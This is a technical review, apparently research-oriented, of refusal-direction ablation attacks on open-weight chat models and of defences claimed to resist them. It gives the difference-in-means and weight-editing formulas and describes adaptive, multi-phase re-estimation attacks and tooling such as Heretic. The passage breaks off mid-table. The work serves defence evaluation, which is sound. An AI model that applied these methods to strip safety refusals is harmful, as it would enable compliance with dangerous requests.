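# Adaptive attacks for testing defences against refusal-direction ablation

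## How ablation removes refusal and what a resistant model would have to do

Abliteration stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests by estimating one direction in the model's internal activations, the refusal direction, and removing the part of every activation that lies along it. It requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so it mainly concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers have published several defences that they claim make such models resist abliteration. Each claim rests on the attack the researchers ran against their own model, and almost any defence looks effective against a weak attack.

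### Open weights, safety training and the residual stream

Developers first train a language model on a large body of general text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller and more selective set of examples so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. A company that runs the model on its own machines can also add filters, monitor use and withdraw a faulty version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that few of these measures carry over to a downloaded model, because the user can switch off the filters, alter the weights, and keep and share copies indefinitely. In their example, OpenAI reverted an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic, but it had no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a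 month. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights, where an attacker can edit it.

Chat models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers (between 18 and 80 in the 13 models of the original experiments, described below). The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Each layer adds two updates to that vector. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the update from the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. Because layers add to the stream, an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that some of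 these contributions lie in small subspaces of the stream, where later layers use them. The idea of such channels between layers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

### Finding the direction and removing it

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position, average each set and subtract:

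d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This vector is the difference in means. Dividing it by its own length gives a vector r of length 1, the estimated refusal direction. Directional ablation then replaces every activation h with

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how much of h lies along r. Subtracting that amount of r from h sets the component along r to zero and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged.

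Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the harmful average is (5, 1, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 1, 2). Their difference is d = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). For an activation h = (4, 2, 7), r·h = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8r = (4.8, 0, 6.4) leaves h' = (−0.8, 2, 0.6), whose component along r is zero.

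Applying the same step to the two averages turns both into (0.32, 1, −0.24). The averages always become equal at the layer where d comes from, because they differ only by d. Differences that don't show up in the averages remain, such as how widely each set of activations scatters. A model whose refusals depended on those differences would still refuse.

The same projection can also be built into the weights. Everything in the residual stream arrives there through some matrix W, which turns an input t into a contribution Wt. Replacing W with W' = W − r(rᵀW) removes the r component from each contribution before the model adds it. If every matrix that feeds the stream is edited this way, the stream never has a component along r, because a sum of vectors without one has none either. Arditi and colleagues prove that the result is identical to projecting at run time. Run-time projection needs modified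 software, but the edited weights are an ordinary model file that people can share. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of such uncensored variants are already online.

### The original experiments

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate refusal directions at every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that worked best on held-out prompts. They tested it on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware and physical harm. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these prompts. Removing the direction at all layers and tokens lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe replies.

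In the reverse experiment, the researchers gave the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and added d to the activations at one layer. The models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two experiments show that refusal in these models depends on the direction and that adding the direction is enough to cause it.

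The edit did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after the edit and 79.9% before it. Most other benchmark scores stayed within noise, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell on all 13 models.

Arditi and colleagues present this as an existence proof. They think their method of extracting the direction is probably not optimal and expect others to improve it. They also leave open whether the vector represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". Later work disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal. A model that withstands the 2024 method may therefore still fail against an improved version.

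### Scoring an attack

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that the attacked model complied with, according to a judge. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice affects the measured rate. In one of Arditi and colleagues' examples, an ablated model was asked to prove that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round. A phrase list counts that reply as a successful attack because it contains none of the listed refusal phrases, while a safety classifier counts it as safe.

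Test conditions can matter even more. On HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B had an ASR of 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. Anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight release.

An attack success rate (ASR) should also be compared with the unattacked model's rate of compliance with harmful prompts. Muhamed and colleagues ablated six undefended models and found ASRs from 66.5% for Gemma-2-9B to 90.7% for Qwen3-8B. Mistral-7B reached 86.3%, but it had complied with 40.6% of harmful prompts before ablation, so much of its final figure reflects weak safety training.

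A harm score grades each reply on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than as a yes or no. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses an evaluator called StrongREJECT, which takes into account whether the reply complies and how specific and convincing it is. An average harm score of 0.5 is not the same as an ASR of 50%, because if every reply scores 0.5, the ASR could be 0% or 100%, depending on the judge's threshold.

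A model that produces only gibberish or refuses every request scores well on both measures, because neither response is harmful. To detect the second problem, evaluators also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They often use XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied latent adversarial training, a general safety defence, to Llama-3.2-1B. The model's harm score was 0.003, close to perfect, but its over-refusal rate was 86%.

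### Three meanings of "resistant"

Authors who call a model resistant to ablation may be making any of three claims, and the gaps between them are large.

The weakest is that refusal survives the removal of one given vector, typically the direction estimated before the defence was applied. Suppose a defence in the toy example shifts the contrast into the middle number, so that the harmful average becomes (2, 6, 2) and the harmless one stays at (2, 1, 2). Removing the old r = (0.6, 0, 0.8) leaves the gap of 5 untouched, and the model still refuses. But recomputing the difference in means on the defended model gives (0, 5, 0), and removing that direction closes the gap, so the same method still works against the defended model.

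A much stronger claim is that refusal survives the removal of any vector the attacker can estimate from the defended model. Brugere and colleagues assume an attacker who has the open weights, a private set of harmful and harmless prompts and unlimited offline computing, and who chooses the layer, the strength of the removal and the number of directions removed.

To meet this claim, a model has to represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests so that it can refuse the former and answer the latter, but the attacker's estimator is designed to find that difference. Brugere and colleagues point out that erasing the difference is easy but also removes refusal. A resistant model would have to keep the distinction in a form that its later layers can use but the estimator cannot isolate, present the estimator with a decoy, or have another way to refuse once the estimated direction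 is gone.

Ordinary safety training doesn't push a model towards any of these. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, observe that standard defences train the original model to refuse but don't constrain its abliterated version. When they trained a model against simulated abliteration, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 49%.

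No experiment can show that a defence resists every method of estimating the refusal direction, since some methods haven't been built yet. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the defended model, and they claim only to make estimation-based attacks harder.

The broadest claim is that refusal survives any modification that takes few resources. This covers all tampering, meaning any change to the weights or activations after release, including fine-tuning on harmful examples. The evidence so far is discouraging. Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, searched over settings for each combination of attack and model, and discarded attacks that lowered the model's score on a general capability test by more than 10%. For every model, at least one remaining attack pushed the harm score above 0.74.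 One of the models was protected by ReFAT, a defence that simulates refusal ablation during training.

Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defence can at most make tampering onerous. On that view, a claim of resistance means nothing without a stated threshold for how much computing, data and effort count as onerous. A narrower claim can still be worth making. Brugere and colleagues leave harmful fine-tuning out of their main evaluation and state that a model that passes their tests may still be vulnerable to it.

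### What makes an attack adaptive

The idea of an adaptive attack comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly to make a classifier err. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker can know and do. If the designers change their defence after the test, the attacker can adapt again.

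By this standard, removing the original direction is not adaptive. Computing a re-extracted direction, one estimated afresh on the defended model, barely qualifies, because someone who had never heard of the defence would do the same by running the usual recipe on the downloaded file. Adaptation starts when the attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works. Against a defence that plants a decoy, for example, the attacker can remove the first direction found, keep it removed and estimate again. Muhamed and colleagues test their own decoy defence this way, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. Their threat model excludes gradient-based fine-tuning, so even a perfect result would not show that refusal survives every modification that takes little compute.

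Running a strong published attack with its default settings is not enough to test a new defence. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, those settings were tuned against older defences and may work badly or fail outright against a new one, so the attack's failure reveals little about the defence. Evaluations that attempt adaptive attacks can also be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the original evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that fitting an attack to a defence cannot be automated.

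## Three views of what a test of resistance must include

Researchers disagree about how much a test of ablation resistance must include, but they rarely argue the point directly. Readers mostly have to infer their positions from their threat models, and sometimes only from their choice of attacks. The standard-attack view is that one well-known published attack is enough. The no-training view is that the test must assume an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, but who doesn't train the model. The any-modification view is that the test must cover every way of changing the model that takes few resources, because an attacker who has the weights can use any of them.

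*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a security claim without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. For ablation, there is little dispute that the attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and still works. The disagreement is over what the attacker knows and is allowed to do.

### One standard attack

The best argument for stopping at one published attack is that a researcher who wants to know whether an idea works doesn't need to defeat every possible attacker. When Muhamed and colleagues built their decoy defence for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they used standard ablation to find out which parts of it mattered. The ASR was 85.1% on the undefended model, 72.3% with decoys pointing in random directions and 1.8% with optimised decoys. Because the attack was the same each time, the comparison shows that optimising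 the decoys accounted for most of the drop in ASR.

Broad testing also takes a lot of computation. Brugere and colleagues ran five attacks on seven defences across eight models, and repeated most combinations with different random seeds. This produced 33 harm measurements for each pairing of defence and model, or about 1,800 in all. Casper and colleagues want much broader testing, but concede that trying every tampering attack is computationally prohibitive and that nobody yet knows which configurations are redundant.

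Designers may also legitimately claim that a defence resists only a narrow set of attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks attackers to stay within the threat model the designers stated. An attack outside that model may be valuable research, but it doesn't break the defence, because the designers never claimed to stop it. The paper also defends the narrow threat model common in image research, in which the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. Real attackers face no such limit, but a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Standard ablation can likewise serve as a first test, since a model that fails it needs no further testing.

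Many authors have followed this view in practice, though few argue for it. According to Brugere and colleagues' survey, every earlier defence against abliteration was tested by its developers against at most one ablation-type attack.

The view is weakest in its claim that defences can be compared with little effort. Muhamed and colleagues tested six trained defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including Circuit Breakers, ReFAT and RepBend, which reshapes the model's internal representations. Under standard ablation, the ASRs of these three were 1.1%, 4.4% and 4.8%. The researchers then used multi-phase ablation, which estimates a new direction up to eight times while keeping the earlier ones removed. The highest ASRs were 75% for Circuit Breakers, 60% for ReFAT and 58% for RepBend. This reversed the ranking, so someone choosing among the three by the standard test would have picked the one that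 did worst under the stronger attack. The comparison covers only one model, and ReFAT's figure partly reflects damaged output.

### An attacker who adapts but does not train

Kerckhoffs's principle is the main reason to assume that the attacker knows the defence, but it allows small secrets. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the defender must be able to replace such a secret easily if it leaks, and the attacker must be unable to extract it. A cryptographic key can meet both conditions, but a decoy direction stored in a downloadable model can't meet the first, because the developer can't change it in copies that people already have. The second is doubtful too, since an attacker can search the file for as long as they like.

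Muhamed and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence is in place and can read the weights, record and change activations, and edit the model. They also assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the defence and cannot use gradient-based fine-tuning.

The missing copy matters when the original model is already public. A company that hardens its own model before first releasing it can keep the original private. But Muhamed and colleagues also have in mind hosting platforms and downstream distributors, which often handle public models. An attacker can then download the original and ablate that instead of the defended version.

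They leave out fine-tuning because, they argue, most people who tamper with open-weight models use automated tools that don't train the model, since these are the easiest route. One such tool, Heretic, searches over ablation settings and writes out an edited model, and its user needs no machine-learning expertise. If this empirical claim is right, a defence that defeats these tools would stop most of the people who now strip refusal from models, even if an expert could still get through.

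Muhamed and colleagues state the claim in their threat model but do not count how many people use either route. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Present habits may also be a poor guide to what people would do once a defence worked. People use ablation because it is easy and effective, and if it stopped working, some of them would switch to the next easiest method.

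Brugere and colleagues also exclude fine-tuning, but because they treat it as a separate threat with its own defences and evaluations. The exclusion makes most sense as a way to test only whether the attacker can still estimate a usable refusal direction. Fine-tuning can restore compliance without estimating any direction, so a defence could fail a test that included it even if the attacker could no longer estimate a usable one. The exclusion is odd as a description of a real attacker, since anyone with the unlimited computing they assume could also fine-tune.

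Brugere and colleagues assumed an attacker with an unlimited budget, but their experiments tested only part of what such an attacker could do. They selected the best layer for each attack but otherwise ran published methods in their published configurations. The prompts they used to estimate the refusal direction largely overlapped with those used to train their own defence, INSEP, although they also tested an attacker with a separate set of prompts.

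### Any cheap modification

Hossain and colleagues argue that someone with full access to the weights can use any modification strategy, so a worst-case test should report the greatest damage that any attack in the suite achieves under any of the settings tried. Casper and colleagues list some strategies besides fine-tuning and ablation. An attacker can prune a model by deleting some of its weights, quantise it by storing them at lower precision, merge it with another model, or distil it by training a second model to imitate it. Researchers have found that each of these can weaken safety, but they have mostly tested tamper-resistant training against fine-tuning alone.

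Casper and colleagues warn that with narrower tests, an evaluator may miss harm that a modified model could do, and a developer who knows which attacks are in the test can pass it with superficial safeguards. They also doubt that the cost of fine-tuning protects anyone. Even if a model withstands thousands of training steps, an attacker may be able to run them in minutes for tens of dollars. Yet they know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

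In practice, though, a test of "any modification" is still a list of attacks, and the list can have surprising gaps. Hossain and colleagues ran eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack that perturbs the model's internal representations of its input. They did not test directional ablation, so a model could do well in their experiments and still lose its refusals to that 2024 method. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that no framework yet covers the full range of tampering.

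The any-modification view also requires the evaluator to set a budget for the attack, since enough training undoes any safeguard. Casper and colleagues note that researchers variously count tokens, training steps, computing and effort, so there is no agreed way to measure that budget.

### The record on image classifiers

Advocates of stronger tests can point to a long run of failed defences in image classification. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this run back to Carlini and Wagner, who showed that an adaptive attacker could evade all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples.

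*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains why many such defences had looked strong. The usual attack on a classifier follows the gradient, which shows how to change the input to increase the classifier's error. The attacker makes a small change, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If a defence removes the gradient or makes it random or misleading, this search no longer finds adversarial examples, even though they still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

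Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on this effect. New attacks that worked around the bad gradients defeated six of them completely and one partially. For four of the seven, accuracy fell to 0%. The other two used adversarial training, which trains the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. The better of these still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, and the results were consistent with its designers' claims.

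Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless defeated all thirteen defences they re-tested. They found that designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and needed only well-known tools, so the fault was in how designers tested their defences. The researchers chose the thirteen defences before knowing the results, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general.

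*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* appeared between these two studies, in 2019. It drew guidelines from earlier failures and re-tested no defences. One of its firmest recommendations is that designers stop presenting tests against attackers unaware of the defence as evidence of security. The paper treats passing such a test as a bare minimum that doesn't show whether the defence would withstand later attacks.

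The same thing has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against harmful or manipulative prompts. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence and given large budgets succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. One of these defences was Circuit Breakers, which also appears in many tests of ablation.

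This record strongly supports giving the attacker knowledge of the defence, but it supports the any-modification view much less than it first appears to. The 2018 and 2020 studies broke defences by using better attacks within the threat models the designers had stated. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* even lists altering a network's weights as outside the scope of this research. The case for including fine-tuning therefore has to rest on the fact that open-weight users can do it, and on evidence that it works.

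Not every defence has failed. Adversarial training has held up for years, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly to larger models, doesn't carry over from one threat model to another and somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The most similar defences against ablation train a model to keep refusing while the developer simulates ablation. Tramèr and colleagues warn that if the attack used in training is too weak to find the model's failures, the trained model won't resist a stronger one, and this applies to these defences too.

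### From masked gradients to corrupted estimates

Unlike an attack on an image classifier, standard ablation uses a fixed formula, the difference in means, rather than a step-by-step search. This means no gradient can mislead it and no search can stop too early. The estimate can still be wrong, because the formula always returns a vector and the calculation doesn't show whether refusal depends on it.

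Muhamed and colleagues designed their defence to cause exactly this failure. On harmful prompts it adds a large signal to the activations at right angles to the refusal direction, so that the difference in means points mostly at the decoy. They measure the attacker's error by the overlap between the estimated direction and the part of the activation space that carries refusal. An overlap of 1 means that the estimate lies entirely in that part, and 0 means that it lies at right angles to it. When the attacker removes one direction,

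overlap = (length of the refusal part of d) / (length of d)

where d is the difference in means. Suppose the refusal part has length 5 and the decoy adds a part of length 50 at right angles. Then d has length √(5² + 50²) ≈ 50.2, and the overlap is about 0.1. The attacker's estimate is some 84 degrees away from the direction they wanted. In experiments on three models, Muhamed and colleagues found that in the middle layers they targeted, the estimated direction was almost at right angles to the clean one.

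A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Even when d is mostly decoy, removing it still makes the two averages equal at that layer, so the model can keep refusing only if something else distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, such as variation between prompts or signals at other layers. The optimised decoy provides such variation because it is nonlinear. Its size grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so it differs from one harmful prompt to the next. Muhamed and colleagues also tried three simpler, linear mechanisms, against which attacks that recomputed the direction on the defended model reached ASRs of 68%, 86% and 92%.

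A defence that corrupts the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction may leave the weakness in place, as gradient masking can. Developers can check by removing the original direction, which they already have, from the defended model. If the model stops refusing, the defence has hidden the direction without making refusal any less dependent on it, and an attacker who finds it another way will succeed. If the model still refuses, the defence may have changed how refusal works, and the evaluator has to look for whatever refusal now depends on.

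Some of the warning signs for masked gradients also apply here. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* advises suspicion when an attack with more freedom does worse than a simpler one, since this suggests that the stronger attack isn't working properly. Brugere and colleagues' results include an example from the undefended Qwen2.5-7B. Removing a single direction produced an average harm score of 0.80, while an attack that uses a clustering method, the self-organising map, to find and remove several directions reached only 0.20. Because this second attack does so badly on a model with no added defence, a low score from it on a defended model is only weak evidence that the defence works.

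Another check used for attacks on image classifiers doesn't work for ablation. Attackers who can alter an image without limit should be able to fool any classifier, so a success rate below 100% means that the attack is faulty. An unlimited ablation attack would remove every direction and leave a model that produces gibberish, which a harm classifier scores as safe. Evaluators therefore have to find the point where refusal has gone but the model still works, and a defence can look strong because they searched on the wrong side of that point.

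The comparison with image classifiers generally fits ablation better than it fits prompt attacks. Nasr and colleagues report that automated prompt attacks on language models are slow, expensive and hard to tune, and that skilled people often do better. Re-estimating a direction from another layer or another set of prompts is quicker, so a defence's developers have little excuse for not trying it.

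### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five choices that an evaluator has to make.

| Choice | Standard attack | Adaptive, no training | Any cheap modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the direction | Original or re-extracted | Re-extracted, and again after each removal | Re-extracted, as one attack among many |
| Number of directions | One | As many as leave the model coherent | As many as leave the model capable |
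| Search | Published settings | Layers, strengths and numbers of directions | Settings of every attack |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |
| Score | Result of the one attack | Worst result with coherent replies | Worst result with capability preserved |

Estimating the refusal direction again on the defended model reveals whether the defence has only moved it. A defence may also use a decoy direction that dominates only the first estimate, which testers can detect by removing several directions.

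How much search a test should require depends on whose effort counts. Muhamed and colleagues ran Heretic for 200 trials per model, while Hossain and colleagues ran 40 for each combination of attack and model. Nasr and colleagues set no limit in principle and argue that a defence isn't secure in any strong sense if a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. Casper and colleagues accept that making tampering take a lot of effort may be the best that anyone can do. With an open-weight model, however, a single skilled attacker can spend a day finding the right settings, then upload the edited model for everyone else to download. That weakens the argument for basing tests on what most users do now, and it favours large search budgets even in tests that leave out training.

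The argument about sharing also applies to fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model is as easy to upload as an ablated one. A developer may still reasonably claim resistance to ablation alone, as long as nobody presents the claim as protection against people who download the model.

Even when evaluators agree on which attacks to run, how they score the results can change their conclusion about a defence. Brugere and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on Qwen2.5-7B and measured harm scores between 0.002 and 0.862 under five attacks. The average of 0.35 suggests partial protection, but an attacker who can choose would use the attack that scored 0.862, which is slightly higher than the same attack's score on the undefended model. They report both the average, which they call a measure of breadth, and the maximum, which they call a measure of exposure.

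Taking the maximum also has a problem, because the highest harm score may come from a model that the attack has badly damaged. When Hossain and colleagues put no limit on lost capability, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but might have given little practical help with them.

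## What the defence papers tested and reported

Researchers have designed at least six defences specifically to withstand ablation: Extended-Refusal, ReFAT, DeepRefusal, AMRA, INSEP and Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), the decoy defence discussed above. Their headline results can't be ranked against each other because the papers use different metrics, models and versions of ablation. The Extended-Refusal paper reports refusal rates, the AMRA paper a score with no obvious scale, the DDO paper an attack success rate, and the INSEP paper a mix of safety and usefulness.

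### Training a model to refuse differently

Most chat models refuse with a short stock phrase. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one part of the activation space, where an attacker can easily find it. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses outright and gives an ethical reason. Their defence, Extended-Refusal, fine-tunes a model on these refusals mixed with 5,711 ordinary replies, and they applied it to three small chat models.

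They then estimated a direction at every layer and token position of each defended model and removed these directions one at a time. Of the directions whose removal left at least 70% of replies coherent, they kept the one that lowered refusal most. A language model judged the replies to 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusal without the defence, before and after ablation | Refusal with the defence, before and after ablation | Coherent replies with the defence, after ablation |
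|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 96.2% |

Ablation lowered refusal rates by at most 9 percentage points in the defended models, compared with 78 to 80 points in the undefended ones. Some of the remaining "refusals" may be damaged output, because the judge labelled replies only as safe or unsafe, and incoherent text counts as safe. About 11% of the defended Llama-2's replies were incoherent after ablation. Even if the judge counted all of those as refusals, the model still coherently refused about 82% of the questions, four times the undefended rate.

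It is less clear that the gain came from making the refusals longer. The main comparison is between the original chat models and models trained on thousands of additional refusals, so part of the gain might come from more refusal training of any kind.

Abu Shairah and colleagues support their explanation by measuring the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation shrank it by 38% in the undefended Qwen2.5-1.5B and by only 13% in the defended version. They conclude that the defended models keep refusing because their activations still separate the two kinds of prompt. Their Llama-2 figures fit this explanation poorly. The averages in the undefended model were still 83 units apart after ablation, compared with 75 in the defended model before ablation, yet the undefended model had mostly stopped refusing. Distances in two differently trained models may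 not be strictly comparable, but a large gap between the averages clearly doesn't guarantee refusal.

ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training; Yu and colleagues, 2025) and DeepRefusal (Xie and colleagues, 2025) are forms of adversarial training. Developers estimate the refusal direction, remove it during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. They can vary how often they remove it and from what share of the layers in ReFAT, while in DeepRefusal they remove it at random. Kuo and colleagues tested another method of this type, ART (abliteration-resistant tuning).

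Brugere and colleagues surveyed how the developers of these defences tested them. ReFAT's developers ran ablation and four kinds of prompt attack on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. DeepRefusal's developers ran ablation, two prompt attacks and prefilling on four models of about that size. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the reply so that the model continues as though it had already agreed. The survey doesn't record the success rates, whether the developers estimated the refusal direction again after training, or which layers, token positions and prompts they used.

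Those details matter greatly for this kind of defence. Brugere and colleagues argue that the training ties a model's resistance to the particular estimate of the refusal direction that its developers removed, while an attacker can compute another from a different layer, position or set of prompts. Muhamed and colleagues say they were the first to test ReFAT against repeated re-estimation or Heretic.

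### Editing weights to mislead the estimate

AMRA and DDO don't retrain the model. Their developers edit the weights so that the attacker's estimate points somewhere less useful.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with a random substitute, or alias. In the simplest version of AMRA, a matrix adds an output o to the residual stream, r is the refusal direction and a is a fixed random vector. The edited matrix adds this instead:

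o' = o − r(r·o) + a(r·o)

The middle term removes the part of the output along r, exactly as ablation does. The last term adds the same amount back along a. Later layers would not process the new signal correctly, so Truong also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream until their outputs are nearly the same as before.

This edit moves the difference between harmful and harmless prompts without removing it. The toy defence in the first section did the same, and it failed as soon as the attacker recomputed the difference in means. Any resistance AMRA has to re-extraction must therefore come from complications that the toy example leaves out. One possible source is that AMRA edits most of the network. If every matrix has its own alias, a single direction removed everywhere may match the signal at only a few layers.

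Truong recomputed the refusal direction after applying the defence. The resulting refusal scores range from about 10 for an intact model to −18 for one that no longer refuses, with higher scores meaning more refusal.

| Model | Undefended, before → after ablation | AMRA, before → after ablation | Gain after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 → 5.7 | 10.2 → 7.8 | 2.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 → −16.0 | 7.2 → −1.3 | 14.70 |

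The Llama result is weak evidence about the defence because the attack hardly worked on the undefended model. That model's score stayed well above zero, although Muhamed and colleagues' ablation made the same model comply with 85.1% of harmful prompts. A gain of 2.16 points against a weak attack could easily disappear against a better one.

The Gemma result is stronger evidence because the attack plainly worked without the defence. But the defended model's score still fell below zero, and Truong acknowledges that the attack partly succeeds. The edit also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56% to 34%.

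Truong also lists ASRs of 1% to 2% for the undefended and AMRA-protected models. These figures presumably come from models that had not been ablated, because undefended Gemma has an ASR of 2%, which is unlikely for a model whose refusal score has collapsed. If so, the main results do not show how many harmful requests the ablated models answered.

DDO avoids the weakness of a fixed alias by making its decoy nonlinear. Muhamed and colleagues take over one unit of the MLP in each of several layers, choosing units that contributed little to the model's output. Each edited unit measures a, the strength of the refusal signal in its input, and adds a vector along a decoy direction at right angles to refusal. The length of that vector is

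s · β · a² · σ(βa)

where s and β are constants, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B the researchers settled on s = 0.46 and β = 1.30. A refusal signal of 2 then produces a decoy of length 2.2, and a signal of 4 produces one of length 9.5. A signal of −4, as a harmless prompt might give, produces only 0.05. The decoy therefore barely affects harmless prompts.

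To find decoy directions, the researchers repeatedly simulate an attack on the model as they edit it. At each step, they recompute the difference-in-means direction on the current version, remove it, and adjust the decoys so that the removal affects the model's output less. They also penalise lost refusals and changed answers to harmless prompts. A final penalty makes refusals start with the first word, because without it the model learned to open with "Sure" and then refuse mid-sentence. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ASR under standard ablation was 1.8% with the full method, 43% without the simulated attack, and 42% without the first-word penalty.

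On five other models, the full method's ASR under standard ablation ranged from 0% for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to 8% for Qwen3-8B.

The Mistral figure needs careful interpretation. In a separate check without any attack, Muhamed and colleagues found that DDO lowered the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 58% to 18%. Yet the judges found that the defended Mistral complied with only 6% of harmful requests sent to it directly. The two checks used different methods and perhaps different prompts, but together they suggest that many of the model's replies neither refuse in the usual words nor comply. These replies may be refusals that the phrase list missed, or evasive answers. The model's score for ordinary conversation didn't change, so it had not simply broken down.

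### Training the contrast away

INSEP goes after the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that every estimate relies on. Brugere and colleagues project the activations onto the estimated refusal direction, which gives one number per prompt, and measure how well that number separates the two classes:

separability = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

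If the means are 8 and 4 and both variances are 1, separability is 16/2 = 8. If training brings the means to 1 apart and raises both variances to 4, separability falls to 1/8. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't lower separability, because the top and bottom of the ratio shrink equally.

Each training step starts with a random batch of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers automatically select the half of each class that is easiest to tell apart from the other class, and recompute the refusal direction from those prompts. They then update an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the two classes harder to tell apart. Other parts of the objective keep the model refusing what it used to refuse and answering what it used to answer. One part trains it to refuse even when its reply already begins with words of agreement.

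Brugere and colleagues' training worked as intended on Llama-3.2-1B. Before training, a harmful prompt scored higher along the refusal direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time; afterwards, it did so 48.8% of the time, which is about chance. The activations still distinguished the two kinds of prompt, since another direction scored 99.9% on the same measure. Removing that other direction from the defended model didn't restore compliance, which suggests that it tracks what the prompt is about but doesn't control refusal.

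To test how much of the protection comes from reducing separability, the researchers retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method left out and measured the harm score under standard ablation.

| Version of the model | Harm score under standard ablation |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.80 |
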